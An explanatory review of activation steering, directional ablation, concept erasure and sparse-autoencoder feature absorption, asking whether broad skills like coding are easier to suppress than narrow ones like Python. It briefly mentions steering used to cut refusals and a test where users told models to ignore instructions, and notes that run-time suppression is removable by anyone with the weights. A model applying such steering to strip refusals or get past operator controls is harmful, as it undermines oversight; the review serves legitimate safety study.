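# How the breadth of a concept changes whether activation steering can suppress it

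## What activation steering is and what makes a concept broad

Activation steering is a way of controlling a language model while it runs by changing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to turn a prompt into a reply. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less likely to refuse requests, and worse at particular skills.

An operator might want to stop a model from helping with a whole field, such as coding, or with one skill within it, such as Python, while leaving the model otherwise unchanged. It is not obvious which is easier. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, expected steering against coding to work less well than steering against Python, because a field includes many skills and a single adjustment may not suppress them all. In Llama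 2, though, the two worked about equally well. A single skill could also be the harder one to suppress without affecting related skills, since it may share most of its underlying mechanisms with them.

### How steering works

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and converts it into a score for every token that could come next. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer carries through to the output.

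The usual way to compute a steering vector is difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first to get v = μ₊ − μ₋. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of a "code safety" vector, the average for safe prompts minus the average for malicious ones.

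Two "Python vectors" can differ a good deal in breadth, depending on which texts without Python make up the second set. If those texts are ordinary prose, the vector will point towards code in general as much as towards Python. If they are programs in other languages, the vector should isolate more of what is specific to Python.

With a vector in hand there are two common interventions. The first is addition:

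h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

The second is directional ablation, which first scales the vector to length one, giving u, and then removes whatever part of h lies along it:

h ← h − (h·u)u

The product h·u is a single number, the distance h extends in the direction u. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues proposed the method in 2024, and implementations such as the one in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) apply it at every token position and every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that if the component is removed at only one layer, later layers can write it back.

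Addition moves every vector by the same amount, even in text unrelated to the concept. Ablation removes only the component a vector already has along the concept's direction, and it has no coefficient to tune. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided variant of ablation in training, which removes that component only where it points towards the concept.

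The effect of adding αv depends heavily on α. A small α changes the probability of each next token only slightly, which rarely changes what the model writes. If it lowers the probability of a Python keyword from 95% to 90%, the keyword still usually appears. When α is so large that αv is much larger than h, little except the direction of v remains, because the model rescales its residual stream before using it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output scores then converge to values that depend on v and not on the prompt.

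Between these extremes there is usually a workable range. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the general loss in prediction quality grows with the square of the steering strength α near zero, so a modest push always reduces quality, but only slightly. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same U-shaped curve.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked a model "What is machine learning?" while steering it towards emojis. Too little steering gave a plain answer, the right amount gave an answer with emojis, and too much gave a string of emojis. The width of the useful range varied a lot across their 150 concepts, and some concepts went from no effect to nonsense with a small increase in steering strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, likewise found that the expression of a trait rises and then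 falls as the steering coefficient grows, while coherence only falls.

Steering against coding and against Python at the same coefficient α is a poor comparison because the two vectors may differ in length. The scale of the residual stream also differs between layers and models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) addresses both problems by scaling each vector to length one and expressing the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length. The best fraction may still differ between concepts, so a fair test tries a range of coefficients for each.

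### Concepts as directions

Both interventions assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, or at most to a small set of directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and there is decent evidence for a version of it. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ablated the directions of 17 concepts in 29 models and measured how far apart texts with and without the concept remained in activation space. The separation fell by 66.3% on average, against 0.07% for random directions. This result does not directly measure how ablation affects what the models write. Henry also found that a concept's direction changes across layers. The cosine between the direction at the start and at the end of the layers where a concept takes shape averaged 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

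In contrast to the single-axis account, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that components at right angles to a concept's axis also help or hinder its activation. This would explain why a vector that separates two sets of texts well can still steer badly.

Correlation between concepts is a deeper difficulty. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out several conditions for removing a concept cleanly, including that what remains should carry no information about the concept, what is removed should carry no other information, and the model's other information should survive. The paper uses a toy case to show why a naive test of the first condition fails. If "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the verb reveals the number, so removing every trace of number also removes the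 information about which verb was used. Similarly, the fact that a text is code is evidence that it is Python, so removing every trace of Python also removes some information about coding.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without needing someone to name a concept and supply examples, as difference in means does. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large learned set. A penalty during training keeps the number of latents active at once small. Another language model then usually writes a description of each latent, and an experimenter can steer with a latent as with any other vector. SAEs are attractive for studying breadth because the training process, rather than the experimenter, determines how finely concepts are divided. They have a mixed record as steering tools. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and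 colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that they did worse than difference in means.

### Three meanings of "broad"

Breadth here means how many distinct sub-skills or sub-concepts a concept covers. Coding is broader than Python because it also includes Java, SQL and other programming languages.

Specification level, which is how exactly a target behaviour is described, differs from breadth. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one goal, making a model's prose more redundant, at three levels. The first asks only for more redundancy. The second asks for a particular method, an immediate paraphrase. The third requires the output to contain the characters "(i.e.,". These levels are not related in the way a field is to a skill within it, because a required string is a way of checking for a behaviour and hardly a skill.

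Directional disagreement is how much a concept's direction changes from one context to another. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure it by collecting 500 difference vectors per concept, from five pairs of contrasting prompts applied to each of 100 questions. They divide the average cosine among vectors from the same question by the average cosine among all the vectors. A ratio near 1 means the direction stays about the same across questions, and a higher ratio means it varies more. Across 20 concepts, higher ratios were associated with worse steering at the best setting found (a correlation of −0.46) and a longer search for that setting (0.44). Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, across 36 datasets, steering vectors worked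 best where the individual difference vectors aligned with their average.

Xu and colleagues use "granularity" for specification level, while Robertson and colleagues use "concept granularity" for directional disagreement. So a finding that steering gets worse at "finer granularity" is different from a finding that it gets worse at "higher granularity", and neither is about how a broad concept like coding differs from a narrower one like Python.

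Breadth is plausibly linked to disagreement among the directions of a concept's parts. If ten sub-skills have directions at right angles to one another, their average has a cosine of only about 0.32 with each, and ablating that average direction shortens each of the ten by about 5%. Steering against the whole field would then have little effect on its parts. If the ten directions instead share a large common component, the average preserves that component, and removing it affects all ten. Whether breadth is an obstacle therefore depends on how much the parts of a concept have in common inside the model, which only experiments can determine.

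### What counts as suppression

An operator who says a model "cannot help" with something may be talking about expression, which is whether the model tends to produce it, or ability, which is whether the model can do it when asked. A model steered away from writing Python might answer every programming question in JavaScript but still know Python well enough to predict correctly what a Python function returns.

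Steering mostly changes what a model expresses rather than what it knows. *CRISP* (2025) notes that interventions at run time leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the interventions. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), adding or ablating a concept vector in Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B changed behaviour as intended, but scores on tests of hazardous and general knowledge either stayed the same or fell together. Reviews of unlearning, the field that tries to make models forget, also distinguish expression from knowledge. *SoK* (2025) separates methods that aim to suppress knowledge from methods that aim to remove it, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns that knowledge is not necessarily gone because a model doesn't output it. Reliably suppressing expression may be enough for a model that users reach only through the operator's servers, but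 it is not enough for a model that anyone can download.

Most published tests of steering measure whether it can induce a concept, but the operator wants to suppress one. In *AXBENCH*, a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A vector that scores well on this test may still fail at suppression. It can make a model write code by triggering just one of the ways the model produces code, but to prevent code it has to block all of them, and a broad concept presumably has more.

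Wu, Yu and colleagues are among the few to test both inducing and suppressing concepts. They took vectors trained to induce concepts, applied them with negative coefficients to prompts that called for the concept, and reversed the concept score so that responses without the concept scored higher. The vectors suppressed concepts, but a written instruction to avoid the concept worked better, scoring about 1.40 on the smallest model against 1.21 or less for steering. Steering did better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. In that test, on the largest model and with a separate set of rule-like concepts, steering scored 0.73 and the written instruction at most 0.28.

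### Scoring a suppression

A useful score needs at least two numbers, the loss on the target and the loss elsewhere (collateral damage). Without the second, a model that produces only gibberish would count as having successfully suppressed Python.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) sets limits on the collateral damage from steering. For each of seven behaviours, Raj picks the coefficient with the largest effect that keeps the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, allowing for statistical error, and then tests that setting on fresh questions. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings held up on both the behaviour and the benchmarks under the 1-point limit, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit. Some settings that stayed within the limit still harmed skills outside the three benchmarks. If an operator removes Python, for example, the obvious place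 to look for such harm is Java, which a school science test would not cover.

The remaining requirement is a control. Any large enough disturbance will damage coding, so the experimenter has to show that steering along this direction has a larger effect than steering equally hard along another, such as a random one. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating the fitted direction in two batches cut an unwanted behaviour from 21 and 23 completions out of 50 to 9 and 5. Ablating a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most completions.

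Random directions are a weak control, however, because in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly all of them lie almost at right angles to the target. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared them with a stricter control, vectors built from the same pairs of examples with the positive and negative labels swapped at random. On one behaviour in Qwen3-14B, the real vector beat all 320 random directions but lost to four of the 320 label-swapped vectors. Those four had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the real vector. A label-swapped vector can therefore contain much of the signal it is meant to lack, which makes a narrow win over it hard to interpret. Van der Weij and colleagues instead shuffled the numbers inside the vector, which preserves their mean and spread.

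Testing a single random direction also gives weak evidence, because random directions can sometimes change the outcome themselves. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction moved the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Matching controls by vector length is debatable too, since two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore match their controls on how far each one shifts the model's predictions on neutral text.

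A broad target has an advantage over a narrow one that comes purely from how damage is scored, and no control removes it. Damage to Java counts as success when the target is coding, but as collateral damage when the target is Python. A vector that impaired all programming equally would therefore look precise in the first test and imprecise in the second.

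## How models arrange general and specific concepts: animals, places and occupations

Most research on what the narrower concepts within a broad concept have in common inside a model uses taxonomies of things such as animals, places and occupations, because there is little dispute about how to classify them. For example, a sparrow is a bird, and a bird is an animal.

### Bird as animal plus a separate component

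Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the vector for "bird" equals the vector for "animal" plus a component at right angles to it, and that the vector for "mammal" equals the same animal vector plus a different component. This is linear nesting, with animal as the parent concept and bird and mammal as its children.

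Their argument starts from what a good steering vector should do. Adding the animal vector should make the model more likely to write about an animal and change nothing else. In particular, it should not make a bird more likely relative to a mammal, because then it would be partly a bird vector. Now subtract the animal vector from the bird vector. Adding this difference favours birds over other animals, so it only affects a choice within the animal category. The animal vector must leave such choices alone, and Park and colleagues prove that this requires a right angle:

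animal · (bird − animal) = 0

The same reasoning applies at every level of a hierarchy, so each step from a general concept to a more specific one adds a component at right angles to all the earlier ones. Under the same definition, every animal word has the same dot product with the animal vector, so "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy this only approximately, with variation among animal words that is small compared with the gap between them and other words.

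If concepts nest like this, removing the animal vector should weaken the model's representations of all animals. Removing the bird vector should also weaken its representations of mammals, because the bird vector contains the animal vector. To suppress birds without also suppressing mammals, an experimenter would have to remove only the difference between the two vectors (bird − animal).

Park and colleagues tested their account on the model's output vectors. Each token has one, and its dot product with the final residual stream gives that token's score as the next token. Researchers can therefore examine the vector for any single-token word without running the model on text. Park and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that files English words under progressively more general ones, and used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the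 vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. They found much the same pattern for nouns in Llama 3 8B.

For each category, the experimenters fitted a vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the experimenters shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members averaged close to 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's was close to 0, as the theory predicts.

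They also calculated how steering with a parent contrast would change the output scores. Adding the vector that leads from plants to animals raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. Two other pairs of contrasts gave similar results. Steering on the broad contrast therefore preserved the balance between the two narrower categories, but not between individual words. The standard deviation for the reptile and mammal words was 1.22, and a shift of that size more than triples the odds of one word against another.

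These results are hard to apply to steering for two reasons. First, experimenters usually steer at middle layers, whereas Park and colleagues examined only the output layer, and their way of measuring angles does not apply to earlier layers. Second, the right angles appear only after whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they spread equally in every direction. Directional ablation normally works in the original coordinates, where the cosines are not close to 0, so ablating the animal vector might also change the balance between birds and mammals.

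### How much the right angles prove

Right angles are easy to find in spaces with thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied Park and colleagues' code to categories that should not nest. Categories of randomly chosen, unrelated objects showed the same right angles as the animal hierarchy. Joy appeared to be at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Random token vectors from before any training gave the same results. The post attributes these results to whitening, which pushes token vectors apart, and to high dimension. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, where 0 is a right angle.

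Even a meaningless category can pass the test. Suppose three unrelated words have vectors a, b and c, each of length one and at right angles to the others. If we group them into a category and use their average, (a + b + c)/3, as the parent vector, then the dot product of a with the parent is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. The parent is therefore at an exact right angle to a − parent.

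Park and colleagues also derive a similar result and ran a control for it. They estimated the vectors for each parent and child concept from a separately drawn 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. The right angles then disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is probably because the average of unrelated words changes with the choice of words, while a component that all the words share does not.

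The similarity between siblings is better evidence of a shared component. The vectors for closely related categories, such as bird and mammal, had substantial cosines with each other, while siblings in the shuffled data were nearly at right angles. This finding is also more useful for suppression, because a right angle between parent and difference can occur with a large shared component, a small one or none.

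### An illustration with three programming languages

An invented example shows how the shared component affects suppression. Suppose ordinary prose sits at the origin of activation space. Code in every language shares a coding vector p of length 3. Python, Java and a third language add their own components q₁, q₂ and q₃, each of length 1, and all four vectors are perpendicular. Python is then at p + q₁ and Java at p + q₂.

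Contrasting code in all three languages with prose gives the average coding vector, p + (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3. Contrasting only Python with prose gives p + q₁. These two vectors have a cosine of 0.97, so steering against "coding" and steering against "Python" would be almost the same intervention. Contrasting Python with the other two languages cancels p and gives q₁ − (q₂ + q₃)/2.

Directional ablation with each of these vectors leaves the following:

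| Vector ablated | What is left of Python | What is left of Java |
|---|---|---|
| Code against prose | (2q₁ − q₂ − q₃)/3 | (2q₂ − q₁ − q₃)/3 |
| Python against prose | nothing | 0.1p + q₂ − 0.9q₁ |
| Python against other languages | p + (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 | p + q₁/3 + 5q₂/6 − q₃/6 |

The contrasting texts used to make a vector determine how narrowly ablating it suppresses a concept. Ablating a Python vector made against prose leaves Java with only 10% of the shared coding component, so an operator who wanted to remove only Python would also remove most of what identifies Java as code. If the vector is made against other languages instead, both Java and Python keep all of the shared component. Python ends up exactly at the average coding vector, which represents code in no particular language.

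Java also changes somewhat in the last row. It gains a third of Python's component and loses a sixth of its own, because ordinary ablation removes negative components along the direction as well as positive ones. One-sided ablation would leave Java unchanged.

The size of p matters as much as the contrast. With p at length 3, ablating the average coding vector leaves about 7% of Python's squared length. If p had length 0.5, the same ablation would leave 53%, because most of each language's vector would be specific to that language. Ablating the Python-versus-prose vector would then leave Java with 80% of p. A weak shared component therefore makes the broad concept harder to suppress with one vector, and the narrow concept easier to suppress without affecting related ones.

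Real activations are messier than this. Some programming languages have more in common than others, activations for prose vary, and a model may still write code when little of the vector remains.

### Replacing a parent in the middle layers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the middle layers and included names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". In their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, they gave a model phrases such as "Tokyo is part of" and fitted a linear map from the vector for the child (Tokyo) at an earlier layer to the vector for its parent (Japan) at a later layer. Running the map backwards gives each parent a direction among the child vectors, such as a "part of Japan" direction.

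They did this for four models from the Llama and Qwen families, in five domains: places, people's occupations, organisations, organisms and research topics. They fitted a separate map for each level of each domain's hierarchy, using only relations that the model had already learned, and tested the maps on branches they had not used for fitting. For places, for instance, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

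Their first measure, accuracy, is the share of children for which the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector. The second, causal success, measures whether editing a child's vector moves it to a different parent. To move Paris from France to Germany, they edited the vector for Paris at every layer, subtracting the "part of France" direction and adding the "part of Germany" direction. They counted a success if the model then scored Germany above France.

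On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.75 and causal success was 0.56. Random changes of the same size succeeded 0.14% of the time. The causal measure is lenient, since the new parent only has to rank above the old one. By a stricter measure, the new parent was the top answer among all the choices in 31.1% of cases after the edit, up from 1.0% before it.

A simpler baseline used the average vector of each parent's children as that parent's direction. It reached an accuracy of 0.40 and a causal success of 0.16. Replacing one such average with another is similar to steering with a difference in means, so a weak result from a difference-in-means vector doesn't prove the model lacks a usable direction for the concept.

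Results also varied a lot between domains. The table below includes only examples that all four models answered correctly, so its numbers differ somewhat from the overall figures.

| Domain | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Causal success, Llama 3.1 8B | Causal success, range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Occupations | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.25–0.69 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.46–0.75 |
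| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.12–0.65 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.12–0.19 |

Of the five kinds of concept, research topics are the closest to the fields of expertise that an operator might want to switch off, and they had the weakest causal results. The maps identified a topic's parent field in 53% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but pushing along the same directions changed the model's answer in only 12% to 19%. The activations contain the information, but these directions have little effect on how the model uses it. The gap is not limited to research topics, since Qwen3 14B had 80% accuracy on organisms but only 12% causal success.

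Sakata and colleagues then varied how many dimensions they kept when running the map backwards. On Llama 3.1 8B, both measures peaked at about 150 to 250 of the 4,096 dimensions. These dimensions cover all the parent concepts at one level of one domain, so the result does not mean that suppressing a single concept takes 200 dimensions.

These dimensions differ from domain to domain. A single map for all domains and levels had an accuracy of 0.66 but a causal success of only 0.36, while one map per domain reached 0.72 and 0.51. A map fitted in one domain often identified parents in another fairly well, but steering with it was much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The domains still resembled one another in shape. Sakata and colleagues measured how clusters and loops form among the points and found an average distance of 1.88 between two hierarchical domains,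 compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a non-hierarchical baseline. The models seem to repeat a similar arrangement in different parts of activation space, so an operator would need to fit new directions for each domain.

The experiment most relevant to nesting changed only a concept's direct parent and then tested whether its higher ancestors changed too. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, its region should remain Eastern Asia and its continent Asia. If it moves to France, they should become Western Europe and Europe. In Llama 3.1 8B, when the new country was in the same region, the country changed in 42% of cases, and the region and the continent each stayed the same in 85%. Some of that stability must come from edits too weak to change anything. When the new country was on another continent, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%.

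The continent changed more often than the country, the reverse of what one would expect if the model first determined the country and then derived the continent from it. A more natural explanation is that the vector from Japan to France contains a component from Asia to Europe, as nesting would predict. In a vector from Japan to China, the Asian component would cancel, just as p cancels when Python is contrasted with other languages.

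The evidence for this is partial. Averaged over all five domains, only 30% to 45% of the expected changes occurred, depending on the model. Sakata and colleagues caution that their results are aggregates and don't show that an edit consistently rewrites a whole chain of ancestors for any one item. They also replaced one parent with another, which may be easier than suppressing a parent without replacing it.

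### Why related concepts share a direction

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) argues that nested vectors follow from which words appear near each other in text. They need not come from a mechanism that uses the nesting, such as one that selects "animal" first and then a particular animal.

They begin with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words that occur around it. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear together more often than by chance, and this excess shrinks as the distance between them grows. In Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, the excess fell by about 70% with each additional step through the hierarchy.

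They use this to derive how the vectors must be arranged. In a symmetrical tree, for example, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree, swapping the two branches under any node leaves it unchanged. The main axes along which the word vectors vary must have the same symmetry, so on each axis two sibling branches have either the same values or opposite signs.

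Broad splits account for at least as much variation as narrow ones. This is because the matrix that describes a split within a small branch is one corner of the matrix for a split within a larger branch, and the largest eigenvalue of such a corner cannot exceed that of the full matrix. The first axis is common to all the words, the next separates plants from animals, and the ones after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

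Nava and Wyart tested this prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading axes matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did, both in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. The Gemma result held with and without whitening, so whitening alone can't explain it.

They also built artificial word vectors from only their fitted co-occurrence curve and repeated Park and colleagues' test on them. The child-minus-parent vectors were again nearly perpendicular to their parent vectors, and using the wrong parent moved the angle clearly away from 90 degrees.

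Finding nested vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the parent component as a switch. A training corpus in which "owl" often appears near "bird" may be enough to produce them. The theory does not rule out an effect of the shared component, which contributes directly to each word's score at the output layer, regardless of its origin. Only interventions can establish what it does in middle layers, where Sakata and colleagues' results vary widely between domains. The theory applies to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart leave open how training a transformer leads to the same arrangement. They also excluded ambiguous words.

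If programming follows the same statistics, the coarse-to-fine ordering suggests that code and prose should differ along a larger axis than Python and Java do. A Python vector made by contrasting Python with prose would then consist mostly of the code axis, as in the invented example, and code, the broader concept, would be easier to find and remove than Python. This is an extrapolation, because Nava and Wyart tested only words in WordNet.

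### How many dimensions an erasure needs

Directional ablation removes one dimension, which may not be enough for a concept with many parts. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers, which rely on weighted sums of the activations, can predict a concept no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class of that concept.

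To make the class averages equal, an eraser that works by projection has to remove every direction in which they differ. Two averages differ along a line, the differences among three can span a plane, and the differences among k can span up to k − 1 dimensions. Guerner and colleagues use the same count when they define the subspace that belongs to a concept. The eraser has to remove fewer dimensions if the averages line up, as they would if three classes were low, medium and high amounts of one thing.

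The number of dimensions that must be erased depends on how many classes the operator wants to make indistinguishable. "Code or prose" has two classes, however many programming languages there are, so erasing the distinction takes one dimension. This only makes the average of all code equal to the average of all prose. In the invented example, Python ends up at (2q₁ − q₂ − q₃)/3, away from prose, so a linear classifier could still pick it out. Making all three languages indistinguishable from prose requires merging four classes, which takes three dimensions.

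Making every part of a broader concept undetectable can therefore require removing more dimensions. A field with 20 sub-skills could need up to 20. The extra dimensions matter less when the shared component, p, is longer. With p at length 3, removing the first dimension already eliminates 93% of each language's squared length.

Removing more dimensions than necessary damages other information in the model. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, a concept with 18 classes such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Their method removed 17 dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360 and still did not fully hide the concept.

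The way a method removes the dimensions also matters. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Their method raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73. Another method, which also targets the directions linked to part of speech but ignores correlations among the features, raised it to 3.24. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. Some of the rise to 1.73 is unavoidable because the model relies on part of speech to predict text. The further rise to 3.24 suggests that the second method also damaged other information.

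LEACE limits the damage by making the smallest average change that gives every class the same mean activation. It whitens the activations, removes the directions associated with the concept, and then reverses the whitening. Ordinary directional ablation skips the whitening, so it generally changes the activations more than necessary.

This guarantee is limited because a nonlinear classifier might still recover the concept, and so might the model's later layers, which are nonlinear. Part of speech is also an extremely general concept that applies to every word. Belrose and colleagues call for tests that use much narrower concepts and measure changes in the model's behaviour, and comparing Python with coding requires this kind of evidence.

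### From kinds of things to families of skills

Skills could nest less neatly than animals and places. Every bird is an animal, and "sparrow" nearly always refers to a bird. Python, however, is a language people code in rather than strictly a kind of coding, and most of the tokens in a Python program, such as brackets, variable names and words in comments, could also appear in a program in another language or in ordinary prose. A steering vector for Python therefore has to be computed from long passages rather than from a list of Python words.

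Skills also overlap more. Writing a database query in SQL draws on both programming and knowledge of how organisations store data, so it could have two parents. Sakata and colleagues used only hierarchies in which each item has one parent, and they name multiple parents as a problem for future work. If SQL shares one component with Java and another with data analysis, removing either parent would impair it, and no single tree would predict all the side effects.

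The larger difference is between classifying something and being able to do it. The taxonomy experiments test whether a model places Tokyo in Japan or treats "sparrow" as a bird word. Even the research-topic test only requires a model to match a topic to its field, which it could do without being able to solve any problem in that field. Park and colleagues' 364 verb categories include words for activities, but a vector for the word "program" controls how likely the model is to write that word, and may be largely unrelated to whether the model can write a working program.

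## General and specific features in sparse autoencoders

In the taxonomy experiments, people supplied the hierarchy and then looked for directions to match it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents first, and people interpret them afterwards. If an SAE had one latent for coding and another for Python, an operator could try to switch off either one. SAEs do learn both general and specific latents, but the sparsity penalty, which keeps few latents active at once, tends to leave the general ones inactive on some inputs they should cover.

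An SAE's encoder computes each latent's activation on a token, which is zero for most latents. Its decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results to approximate the residual stream. To switch a latent off, an experimenter sets its activation to zero, which subtracts its contribution. Unlike directional ablation, this changes nothing on a token where the latent is inactive, even if the residual stream has a large component in the latent's direction.

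### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger SAE has separate latents for algebra and geometry. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The general direction becomes part of each specific latent's direction, because every comma is a punctuation mark. To switch off punctuation, an operator would then have to find all the specific latents.

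Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but fails to activate in some cases where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first described it in *A is for Absorption*. They looked for latents that represent a token's first letter, which is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which represents "short" in its various forms, was active instead.

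Latent 1085 carried the information about the first letter. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction, which the experimenters found with a linear classifier, was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Zeroing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the experimenters removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085 before repeating the test.

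The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose s is the direction for "starts with S", w is a direction at right angles to it for everything else about "short", and both have length 1. The activation for "short" is then s + w, the same arrangement as in linear nesting. An SAE with two latents can represent it in two ways:

- One latent has direction s and the other has direction w. Both must be active on "short".
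- The first latent still has direction s but is inactive on "short". The second has direction s + w, so it can represent "short" alone.

Both solutions reproduce "short" and every other S word exactly, so their reconstruction error is the same. The penalty is lower for the second, which needs one active latent for "short" instead of two. If the penalty is on total activation and the latents' directions have length 1, the penalty for "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41.

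This saving depends on "short" always coming with "starts with S". If w also occurred without s, a latent with direction s + w would add an unwanted s. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. A latent for code could fail in the same way on Python, because Python code is always code.

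Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption is often scored as the share of a concept's cases that its main latent misses and other latents cover. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a latent for words starting with S fires on seven out of ten such words but misses "short", "small" and "sound", so the score is 30%.

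### When one general latent replaces several specific ones

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask when an SAE should represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with a single "fruit" latent. They also call this absorption, but here a general latent replaces specific ones, whereas in the "short" example a specific latent took over part of a general one's function.

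In their model, v is the direction that the family shares, and each child concept i has its own direction rᵢ. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A child's vector is v + αrᵢ, where α is the size of the part that is specific to that child. If k children are active at once, the activation is

x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The SAE's cost is its squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. With a separate latent for each child, it reproduces x exactly and pays λk. With only a parent latent, it reproduces kv but misses all the child-specific parts, so it pays α²k in error plus λ for one latent. These costs are equal at

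λc = α²k/(k − 1)

When λ is above this value, the single parent latent gives a lower loss than the child latents. For example, with α = 0.5 and k = 3, the boundary is 0.375. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.25 with the parent latent and 1.5 with the child latents. At λ = 0.3, the child latents give the lower loss, 0.9 compared with 1.05.

When only one child is active, using its own latent always gives a lower loss (λ) than using the parent latent (λ + α²). Merging therefore lowers the loss only when members of a family occur together. Fruits often do, but most programs are written in one language, so this mechanism would rarely favor merging Python and Java in an SAE.

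The formula matched simulated data in all 30 settings, with errors of at most 5.3%. This mostly checks the algebra, because the simulation compared the same two quantities as the formula. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also trained SAEs, which were a harder test, and these switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside some child-specific ones.

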